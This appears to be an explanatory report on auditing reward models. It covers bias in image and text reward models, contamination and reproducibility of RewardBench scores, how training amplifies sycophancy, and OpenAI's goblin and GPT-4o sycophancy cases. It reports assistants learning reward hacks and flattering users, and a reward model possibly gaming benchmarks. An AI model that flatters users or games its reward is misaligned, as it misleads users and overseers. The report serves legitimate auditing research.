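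The second part of the audit compared scores for matched pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". This suggests that they treat a White person as the default for almost any description. VQAScore, another scorer, ranked White subjects above Black ones for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, a pattern closer to an ordinary stereotype. For occupations, scores were higher for the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The matching was imperfect, because the pictures sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

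*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that artificial test images can mislead. Xu changed only skin lightness in computer-generated faces and 210 real photographs. On the generated faces, the scorer LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin. On the photographs, it penalised both lightening and darkening, with a small remaining tilt towards lighter skin. One of the other three scorers, HPSv2, also reversed direction. Xu does not dispute the findings on race, since changing skin lightness does not change a face's features or hair. But like the dialect study, these results show that a bias measured on machine-made examples needs confirming on real ones.

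Some biases in image reward models come from the people who labelled the data. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, including when the instructions asked about image fidelity or quality. The effect was larger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

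The researchers then edited each of 40 facial attributes in 100 pictures. This method is broader than testing one suspected feature but narrower than an open search. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five reward models trained on human preferences, but in neither of two scorers trained on other data. Hiring more annotators would not remove this bias if they share it, but asking them a more precise question might reduce it.

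### Reward models with named components

Reward models that break their scores down into named parts still need such searches. ArmoRM, for example, calculates 19 scores with names like "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity", and a small additional network uses the prompt to set how much each one counts towards the total. The names describe what the developers trained the components to predict, so an auditor still has to check what actually affects each score.

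Ordinary preference pairs are poorly suited to this check because the two answers usually differ in several ways. If the "helpfulness" score disagrees with people's choices, people may have chosen for another reason. A better test uses pairs that differ in one quality and are about equal in the rest. An auditor can build them from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, in which people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. A component passes if it gives the higher score to the answer with more of the named quality, and does so more reliably than the other components. ArmoRM's verbosity score does well on such pairs. Its helpfulness score is less distinct, since its safety score is higher for the more helpful answer about as often. A developer who gives "safety" more weight may therefore also be rewarding general helpfulness.

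## Checking whether a reward model's benchmark score can be trusted

Users often choose a reward model by its published benchmark score. That score can mislead because the benchmark tests too little, the training data overlapped with the test, or the software gives different results on different runs. An outsider can check directly for overlap only if the developer has released the training data.

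### The better of two, or the best of four

The first RewardBench, from the Allen Institute, has 2,985 pairs of answers from 23 sources, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so random guessing scores about 50%. By 2025 the leading models scored around 95%, which left little room to tell them apart.

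In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers. To get wrong answers to factual questions, Malik and colleagues told some language models to make subtle errors. For instruction-following, they added constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" and used a program to check which answers complied. Some questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring "red" over "green".

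Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, and the format alone could account for much of that drop. If a reward model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

A high score on either benchmark doesn't rule out the biases described so far, because a bias lowers the score only when the worse answer has the favoured feature. LDL-Reward, a public model with 27 billion parameters, scores 95.0% on RewardBench, but Liu and colleagues report a score of 45.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style. Skywork's second-generation Llama model favours triple spaces on some topics, and few benchmarks would contain them.

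### Overlap in a public dataset

In October 2024, Skywork's first reward models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard. Nathan Lambert, who had helped create the benchmark, then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that the models' training data overlapped with it.

Lambert's script broke the prompts in both datasets into sequences of 7 to 13 words and counted any shared sequence as a match. It found 673 matches, equal to about 23% of the benchmark's items, though a benchmark prompt that matched two of Skywork's sources would count twice. A subset of mathematics problems had the most matches, 233. Six programming subsets, one per language, had 44 to 53 each, for a total of 297. These counts are so similar that much the same problems probably matched in every language.

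The overlap seems to have been accidental. Skywork had included data from Magpie, a method that has a language model write both the user's question and the answer, starting from an empty conversation. The overlapping prompts came from a Magpie dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert thinks that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts and that Llama then reproduced them, but could not establish where each one came from. A dataset can therefore be contaminated even if its developer never looked at the benchmark.

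Lambert published a cleaned copy of the data, and the leaderboard began to flag models known to have trained on the original. Skywork also issued its own corrected version, for which Liu and colleagues removed 4,957 pairs, about 18% of those from the Magpie source. The number of removed pairs exceeds the number of benchmark prompts because many training pairs can share a phrase with one prompt.

The overlap may not have raised the scores. When Skywork retrained both reward models on the corrected data, their RewardBench scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the Llama model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the Gemma model. One likely reason is that Lambert's script matched only prompts. Llama had written new answers to those prompts and ArmoRM had labelled the new answers, so the reward models had probably not seen the benchmark's own answers.

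Other datasets had the same problem on a smaller scale. Saumya Malik posted a list on the data-sharing site Hugging Face of 65 overlaps between RewardBench and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In each case, anyone with the public data could repeat the search, remove the matches and retrain the reward model.

### A suspicious score without the data

Skywork released its second generation of reward models in July 2025 without the training data. The flagship is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all 40 million pairs in Skywork's pool, including about 14 million that the filtering had rejected and whose labels Skywork reversed. Skywork calls it experimental and recommends it only for research. It beat every earlier reward model on all seven benchmarks that Skywork tried.

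This made Zhilin Wang suspicious, partly because scores on these benchmarks correlate poorly with one another (*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, 2025). Wang has a stake in this, having helped develop NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and a reward model that Skywork's paper ranks below Skywork's own.

Wang tested the flagship on 154 multiple-choice pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each prompt ends by telling the assistant to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. A reward model that judges the content should do about as well as before, because the instruction has nothing to do with the question and the answer still states the letter once.

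| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Approximate net loss, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, Llama 8B, 40 million pairs (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 21 |
| Second generation, Llama 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 7 |
| Second generation, Qwen 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 9 |
| First generation, Llama 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 8 |
| First generation, Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 9 |

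The flagship's correct answers fell from 124 to 103, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Only 30 of its answers were wrong at the start, so at most 30 could have changed from wrong to right, in which case 51 changed from right to wrong. Even then, a difference this large would occur less than 3% of the time if both kinds of change were equally likely.

It is less certain that the flagship lost more correct answers than the related models. Its net loss was 14 answers larger than that of the most closely related one, the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs. That difference is clearly significant if no answer in either model changed from wrong to right. But if about 14 or more did across the two models, the difference falls short of the usual 5% threshold (treating the two models' changes as independent). Wang reports only totals, so we can't tell from the published figures whether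 the difference is significant.

The comparison also changes if scores are measured from chance, which is 77 of the 154 pairs. The flagship started 47 correct answers above chance and lost 21 of them, or 45% of its lead. The two first-generation models started only 13 and 15 above chance and lost around 60% of their leads. By this measure the flagship's drop doesn't stand out, although leads as small as the first-generation models' are mostly noise.

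A real difference could also have an innocent explanation. Repeated letters make the final answer easy to find, so deleting them may make a pair harder to judge, which would fit with all five models doing worse. The flagship may have learned to rely on such strings from public training data with a similar format. Training on millions of reversed labels may also have made it more sensitive to small changes in the text. Wang concludes only that the flagship is "possibly (but not definitively)" gaming the benchmarks.

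Wang also observes that the Llama model did much better than the Qwen model trained on the same pairs, and suggests that Llama's earlier training may have interacted with the preference data. The post puts the gap at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those figures compare Qwen with the flagship, which had more data. With equal data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large, but they could arise without any such interaction, because base models differ in ability.

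### Skywork's account of its filtering

The closest thing to a reply is an appendix in a later version of the second-generation paper, which doesn't mention the repeated-letter test. Liu and colleagues say there that they used Lambert's script to remove every training pair whose first prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched the full text of prompts and answers for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words and had a language model review the matches. The model classified none of the new matches as real contamination. Its version number dates from July 2025, so this second check probably came after the release and could not have changed the released models.

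If the first filter worked as described, it should have removed every training pair whose first prompt contained an exact copy of JudgeBench's instruction to repeat the letter, because that instruction is longer than 13 words. The flagship's sensitivity would then have to come from reworded copies, the base model or something other than contamination. Wang points out that word matching misses paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions with reordered options or different punctuation.

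An outsider with the 40 million pairs could search them for the repeated letters in an afternoon, but couldn't tell from the weights alone whether any letters were repeated. Wang argues that this rewards secrecy, since a developer who publishes everything gives critics the means to find overlap.

### Scores that change between runs

Some differences in benchmark scores come from the software. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran the benchmark's evaluation tool three times on the same reward model and data, changing only the batch size (the number of texts processed at once). Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

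RewardBench's developers found several causes:

- The user had formatted the conversations differently from the way the reward model expected.
- The software sometimes cut off the end of a long text, including the marker at which the model produces its score.
- Rounding inside the computer varies slightly with the batch size.
- With models based on DeBERTa, such as the OpenAssistant reward model in the Stanford bias study, a fault gave five identical copies of a text scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

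After some fixes, a stronger reward model's score still changed from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size rose from 1 to 20. The developers concluded that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. Models that give good and bad answers similar scores are affected most, because a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

Skywork's figures vary as well. On the unaltered JudgeBench questions, its paper reports 76.6% for the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs, while Wang measured 74.7%, a difference of three answers. That is small compared with the 21 answers the flagship lost, but not compared with the 7 to 9 its siblings lost. The discrepancy is larger for version 0.2 of Skywork's 2024 Llama model, whose RM-Bench score is 72.1% in Skywork's repository and 64.7% in the later version of the paper. How much the second generation improved on that benchmark therefore depends partly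 on which figure one uses.

Benchmark scores also have sampling error. RewardBench 2 gives its six areas equal weight, although one has only 102 prompts and another 160, so an overall score of 84% has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. An auditor should record the software version, conversation format and batch size, and shouldn't treat a lead of one or two points as strong evidence that one model is better.

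### Labels, hidden tests and new prompts

The leaderboard's contamination flag can only catch developers who publish their data, which perversely puts them at a disadvantage. Wang proposes instead labelling every entry as open-source (with data), open-weight or closed. This wouldn't detect contamination, but it would show readers which scores outsiders can check.

Hidden test sets are harder to game, but outsiders can't check the questions for errors and have to trust whoever keeps them.

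New prompts offer some of the same protection. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the whole set for overlap with twenty common language model tests. The protection weakens once the prompts are public, but they had been public for only about a month when Skywork released its second generation of reward models. The flagship scored 86.5% and the most closely related model 84.1%, compared with 76.5% for INF-ORM, one of the best earlier reward models. This is probably the best evidence that Skywork's progress was largely real, whatever happened with JudgeBench.

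### From benchmark score to trained model

Even an uncontaminated, repeatable score may poorly predict the quality of the assistant that a reward model will produce. RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found the scores helpful but insufficient. Training with a high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse assistant if the reward model came from a different line of base models than the assistant.

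Wang had complained that Skywork's paper contained no results for language models trained with its reward models. The later version includes some, though not for the flagship reward model. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with each of four reward models and averaged the results on four tests of assistants.

| Reward model used in training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Trained Llama 8B | Trained Qwen 7B |
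|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 2024, Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Second generation, Qwen 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Second generation, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The first and third reward models score almost the same on RewardBench, but training with one made the Llama assistant worse, while training with the other improved it by five points. RewardBench 2 ranks all four in the same order as the results after training, although the second and third are only 0.2 points apart on it. There is no sign here that mixing model families hurts, since training with the Llama reward model produced the best Qwen assistant. But four reward models from one developer are a small sample, and the AI judges that graded the assistants may share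 the reward models' biases.

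## How reward flaws reach the trained model, and what its behaviour reveals about them

A reward model that ranks most answers correctly can still do damage, because training pushes the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, and some of those score highly because of the reward model's errors. An auditor can trace such an error from the preference data to the finished assistant. If the reward signal is private, an outsider has to guess at it from the assistant's behaviour.

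### How a small scoring error grows

Suppose an assistant's answers to a mistaken user have scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. One answer in five agrees with the mistake, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 to each of their scores. If an auditor compares a random agreeing answer with a random correcting one, the agreeing answer scores higher 55% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the auditor couldn't rule out that the reward model is neutral.

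Now let the assistant write N answers to each prompt and let the reward model pick the best.

| Answers per prompt (N) | Share of picks that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 64 | 58% |
| 256 | 94% |

Only answers that agree with the mistake can score above 10, and 1% of all answers do. A batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one of these, in which case one of them has the top score. In the other batches, the top answer agrees with the mistake about 20% of the time, as before.

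The growth depends heavily on how the scores are distributed near the top. If they followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the share at N = 64 would be only about 27%, because correcting answers could also reach extreme scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula that covers both cases:

change in the share of agreeing answers = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

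Here A is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, U is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 (lowest-scoring) to 1 (highest-scoring), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Raising U to a high power makes it negligible for all but the highest-scoring answers, so only those matter when N is large.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

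starting probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^5, or about 148, which would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 97%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

The theory also limits what an auditor can conclude from an average bias. If the starting model almost never or almost always agrees with mistakes, its answers vary too little for training to change the share of agreeing answers much at first. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average. An auditor who reports bias strength should therefore also examine the highest scores.

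Shapira and colleagues tested the link between score gaps and behaviour on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made another assistant more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it made that assistant less so. A version of the assistant trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set. Since the scores favoured correction on most prompts, the increases on the minority must have outweighed the decreases elsewhere, or something else in that training contributed.

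### From preference data to reward model

Comparing reward models trained with and without a dataset shows most clearly what that dataset teaches. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeBERTa reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets of web questions, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same three plus Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

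GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation in Anthropic's data for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the data should teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible side effects. The researchers then fitted a regression to each reward model's scores:

score = level for this prompt + b₁ × (feature 1 present) + b₂ × (feature 2 present) + … + error

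They call each coefficient b a *feature imprint*. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the prompt and the other labelled features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a harmless answer beats an otherwise similar harmful one rose from 30% to 89%. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The preference for eloquence existed before training on Anthropic's data, so it came from the base model or the earlier datasets, and the new data weakened it.

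Even after training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of Anthropic's pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier reward model matched the human label but the later one did not. Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", but much of it probably comes from mistaken labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, and on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. If about a quarter of the labels are mistaken, as one reading of Anthropic's own agreement figures suggests, those errors alone would produce a figure close to 26%.

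A feature imprint is a correlation, so a feature missing from the list can distort it. The researchers also found that some feature labels changed when another language model assigned them. In a more direct test, they had a small language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only a change in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new disagreement by 12–13%.

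### From reward model to trained assistant

Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that a small amount of biased data makes a reward model favour lists, also tested whether the bias carries over to an assistant trained using the reward model's scores. They used one reward model trained on data without lists or bold text and three trained with small amounts of biased data added. Each reward model scored five answers from a Llama 3 assistant to each of about 59,000 prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train the assistant on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

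All four trained assistants used lists and bold text more often than the starting model, which already used them a lot. Even the assistant trained with the reward model that had seen no biased data did so, although that reward model showed almost no preference for lists in pairs that differed only in formatting. A nearly neutral result on such pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that training won't change formatting. Lists may accompany something else that the reward model favours, such as thoroughness. Zhang and colleagues say that an assistant can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content, and they expect the bias to grow when the reward model keeps scoring the assistant's new answers during training.

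Shinoda and colleagues give sample answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 assistants before and after DPO with GRM, another public reward model. The answers became longer, with more bold text and more paragraphs. When the researchers froze the reward model's style-related neurons before DPO, the number of paragraphs stayed the same in the Llama example and rose only from five to six in the Gemma example. The same correction had made very little difference to the reward model's benchmark accuracy. A correction that barely changes a reward model's test results can still affect the assistant's answers, though a few samples are weak evidence.

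### When a repair moves the bias

Conversely, a repair can look successful in a test of the reward model but fail in training. *Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, demonstrates this with a simple correction for length. The researchers trained a small Llama assistant by reinforcement learning, using Skywork's second-generation Llama model as the reward model and subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

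| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the assistant expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the assistant also became more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the levels they had before training, so the penalty caused these changes.

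The paper's explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when a developer stops the assistant from gaining reward through one, training pushes harder on the others. Hedges, for instance, make answers longer, and reward models tend to penalise them anyway. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but that rise is small compared with the 15-point loss in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the assistant less room to recall and check facts, in which case part of the loss came from overcorrecting for length. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the one the paper describes.

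An auditor can't use a fixed set of test answers to tell whether a repair to a reward model succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected. The paper proves that all three outcomes can produce identical results on such a set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained assistant will write answers that aren't in the set, and which ones it writes depends on the starting model. The same repaired reward model can improve one assistant and harm another.

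A published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and score, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models tested now tended to score shorter answers higher on general requests, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. In one case, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

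The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the projection method of Fein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this survey. Another 12 improved the quality of the resulting answers, but nobody had checked whether other biases grew. Nobody had measured answer quality for the remaining 13.

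An audit of a repaired reward model therefore has to examine answers that the reward model has influenced, as well as rerun the earlier tests. The paper recommends using the repaired model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two unrelated starting models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. A clean result covers only the features the auditor measured.

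### Working backwards from the trained model

Rearranging the formula for the theoretical optimum gives the same implicit reward that Christian and colleagues computed for Gemma and Llama, with β included:

r(prompt, answer) = β × log(p_trained / p_reference) + c(prompt)

The reference model is the version from just before that training stage. The two p's are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the answer, and c(prompt) is the constant for each prompt.

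Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is any good. The reference model gives one flattering answer a probability of 2% and one critical answer 4%. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities than these, but only the ratios matter.) The trained model gives them 10% and 2%. The log ratios are log 5 = 1.61 for the flattering answer and log 0.5 = −0.69 for the critical one, a difference of 2.30. The unknown constant is the same for both answers and cancels out, so if β is 0.1, the flattering answer's reward was 0.23 points higher.

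By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.23 is only a 56% preference for flattery, but with β = 0.1, training made flattery ten times as likely relative to criticism. An auditor who doesn't know β can't tell from that tenfold increase how strong the preference was. If β was 0.5, the same increase would imply a gap of 1.15 and a 76% preference.

Outsiders can't do the calculation for most commercial models. Companies seldom release the reference model, and their services usually don't give the probability of an answer that the auditor supplies. An older public version is a poor substitute because much may have changed between the two. Even if the calculation succeeded, the unknown constant would limit it to comparing answers to the same prompt.

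The formula also assumes that training had one stage, used one reward and reached the optimum. Commercial developers combine several rewards and also train on written examples. The log ratio between a released assistant and its pretrained version therefore reflects all the training in between, and an answer may have become more likely even if no single reward scored it higher.

### Estimating a reward from samples

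Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The method comes from robotics, and researchers have recently applied it to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward, and the recovered versions distinguished toxic from harmless sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

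Both slightly outperformed the original classifier, which is a problem for an audit because a faithful copy should reproduce the original's mistakes. The researchers had fitted the recovered rewards to sentences already sorted into toxic and harmless, so these rewards may reflect toxicity itself more than the classifier's judgements. Joselowitz and colleagues also found many rewards that performed about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some heavily penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones.

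Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor*. Their method compares the reference model's and the trained model's answers to the same prompts, and assumes that the reward favours the trained model's answers. It produces a probability distribution over possible rewards, which should narrow as more pairs of answers are added. If it widens, the pairs may conflict or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. The method also flags prompts on which the plausible rewards give conflicting results, so that the auditor knows where not to trust the estimate. Even a narrow distribution is only partly reassuring, because the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in a text's embedding.

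The closest reward reconstructions so far are in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Llama 2 model separately with each of five known reward models, including UltraRM and ArmoRM, then tried to reconstruct each reward from the trained model's answers. They gave a new network one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model, and taught it to score the trained model's answer highest. This method needs only samples from both models, not probabilities. The reconstructed scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real ones and agreed with them on 86% of pairs. When the researchers trained the reference model with the reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred the result to the model trained with the real reward 48% of the time.

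Beigi and colleagues then broke the reconstructed reward down into features to find which ones caused undesirable behaviour. In a model with a length bias, these included redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats. However, the auditor needs about 100 to 500 examples of the undesirable behaviour to find these features, so the method is better for explaining known problems than for discovering new ones.

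All three studies had the reference model and a single, known training stage. *IR³* shows that an outsider may not need probabilities, but nobody has shown that the approach works on a commercial assistant with a hidden reference model and several mixed rewards. Until then, an auditor should treat a reward inferred from such an assistant as a description of its behaviour.

### Was a given pair or prompt in the training data?

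A narrower question is whether the developer trained on particular data, which matters to people who suspect that a company used their preference pairs or test questions without permission. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe an existing test for preference pairs:

membership score = p_trained(chosen) / p_reference(chosen) − p_trained(rejected) / p_reference(rejected)

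If the flattering answer in the business example was "chosen" and the critical one "rejected", the score is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. A high score suggests the pair was in the training data. But training on other pairs that favour flattery would also raise the score, so the auditor also needs scores for comparable pairs known not to be in the data.

Training with automatic checkers is harder to detect in the trained model, because the model learns from answers it writes itself and there is no fixed text to look for. Liu and colleagues instead sample several answers to a prompt from the model before and after training, then measure how much the success rate and the model's probabilities changed. The auditor needs the trained model's weights, the checkpoint from before this training stage or a close equivalent, and a working copy of the checker.

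On mathematics problems, the method achieved an AUC of about 0.8, meaning it ranked a random training prompt above a random unused one about 80% of the time. It still reached about 0.7 in some tests where the auditor had to calibrate it on a different public dataset. It does worst on problems the model could already solve, since training on those changes the model little. An AUC of 0.8 is too low to prove that any one prompt was used in training, but a consistent pattern across hundreds of prompts could be persuasive. The method can't be applied directly to human preferences, because no checker can determine whether an answer satisfied them.

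### The goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal. It is a rare account of how a developer found the cause of an odd behaviour, and it shows how much of the investigation depended on private records.

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, staff checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch and "gremlin" by 52%. They saw little reason for alarm. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. A second investigation found these concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78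 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response.

The Nerdy instructions could explain part of this, so OpenAI looked at the training records. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

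That didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, since OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions. Samples from training showed that creature words had also become more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to the habit spreading beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and says reused outputs may have reinforced it. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later training, so a tic rewarded in one round can appear in the training examples for the next. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and staff found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

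| Finding | Records behind it | What outsiders could have found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mentions creatures unusually often | Conversations | The same thing, as users did |
| "Goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 | Counts across all traffic | A rough estimate, by sampling the old and new models |
| Nerdy accounts for 66.7% of goblin mentions | Traffic sorted by personality | That Nerdy mentions goblins more often, but not its share of all mentions |
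| One reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Training outputs with their scores | Nothing |
| The habit also grew without the Nerdy instructions | Samples taken during training | That it appears in both settings, but not how it grew |
| Fine-tuning data contained the words | The training data | Nothing |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Anyone could read the instruction in a file that Codex stores on the user's computer,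 but it showed only that OpenAI knew about the habit.

GPT-5.5 illustrates why inferring a reward from behaviour is risky. An outsider who compared it with earlier models would have seen a strong tendency to mention goblins, but couldn't have told from the outputs alone whether a current reward favoured them or the model had picked up the habit from reused text.

OpenAI reports how many datasets showed the reward favouring mentions of goblins, but not how strongly it favoured them, and a rise of 175% means little without knowing how rare the mentions were before. It also doesn't report a training run with only that reward removed, which would test the explanation directly. The account of the origin is convincing because the mentions were concentrated in one personality, and that personality's reward favoured them. How the behaviour spread to the rest of ChatGPT is less certain.

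### The sycophantic update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the effects, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

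Users noticed the sycophancy within a few days, but OpenAI's own tests had missed it. The standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a flaw in them.

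User ratings may be especially prone to this flaw. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than independent labellers would, because they often believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but the effect would apply to ChatGPT's ratings and to Anthropic's early preference data, for which the same workers wrote the messages and chose between the answers.

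The two cases call for different audits. An auditor with access to the Nerdy reward could have found its bias towards the word "goblin" by scoring answers with and without it. With GPT-4o, the problem seems to have been how the signals were weighted. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and user ratings score flattery 2 points above the correction. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed. An auditor who tested each signal separately would get the same results before and after the update, and would need the weights or the combined score to find the problem.

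## Which level of access answers which question

To audit a private reward signal, an outsider has to ask the developer for documents, scores, data, weights or records. The table lists six levels of access, starting with the deployed model, which anyone can already use. An entry marked P has support from a published study or report, and one marked I is an inference from how the method works.

| Access | Audits that become possible | What stays out of reach | What the developer risks |
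|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model only | Measuring the assistant's habits, such as flattery (P) | Identifying the reward behind a habit, since different rewards can explain the same behaviour (P) | Little that ordinary customers couldn't already learn (I) |
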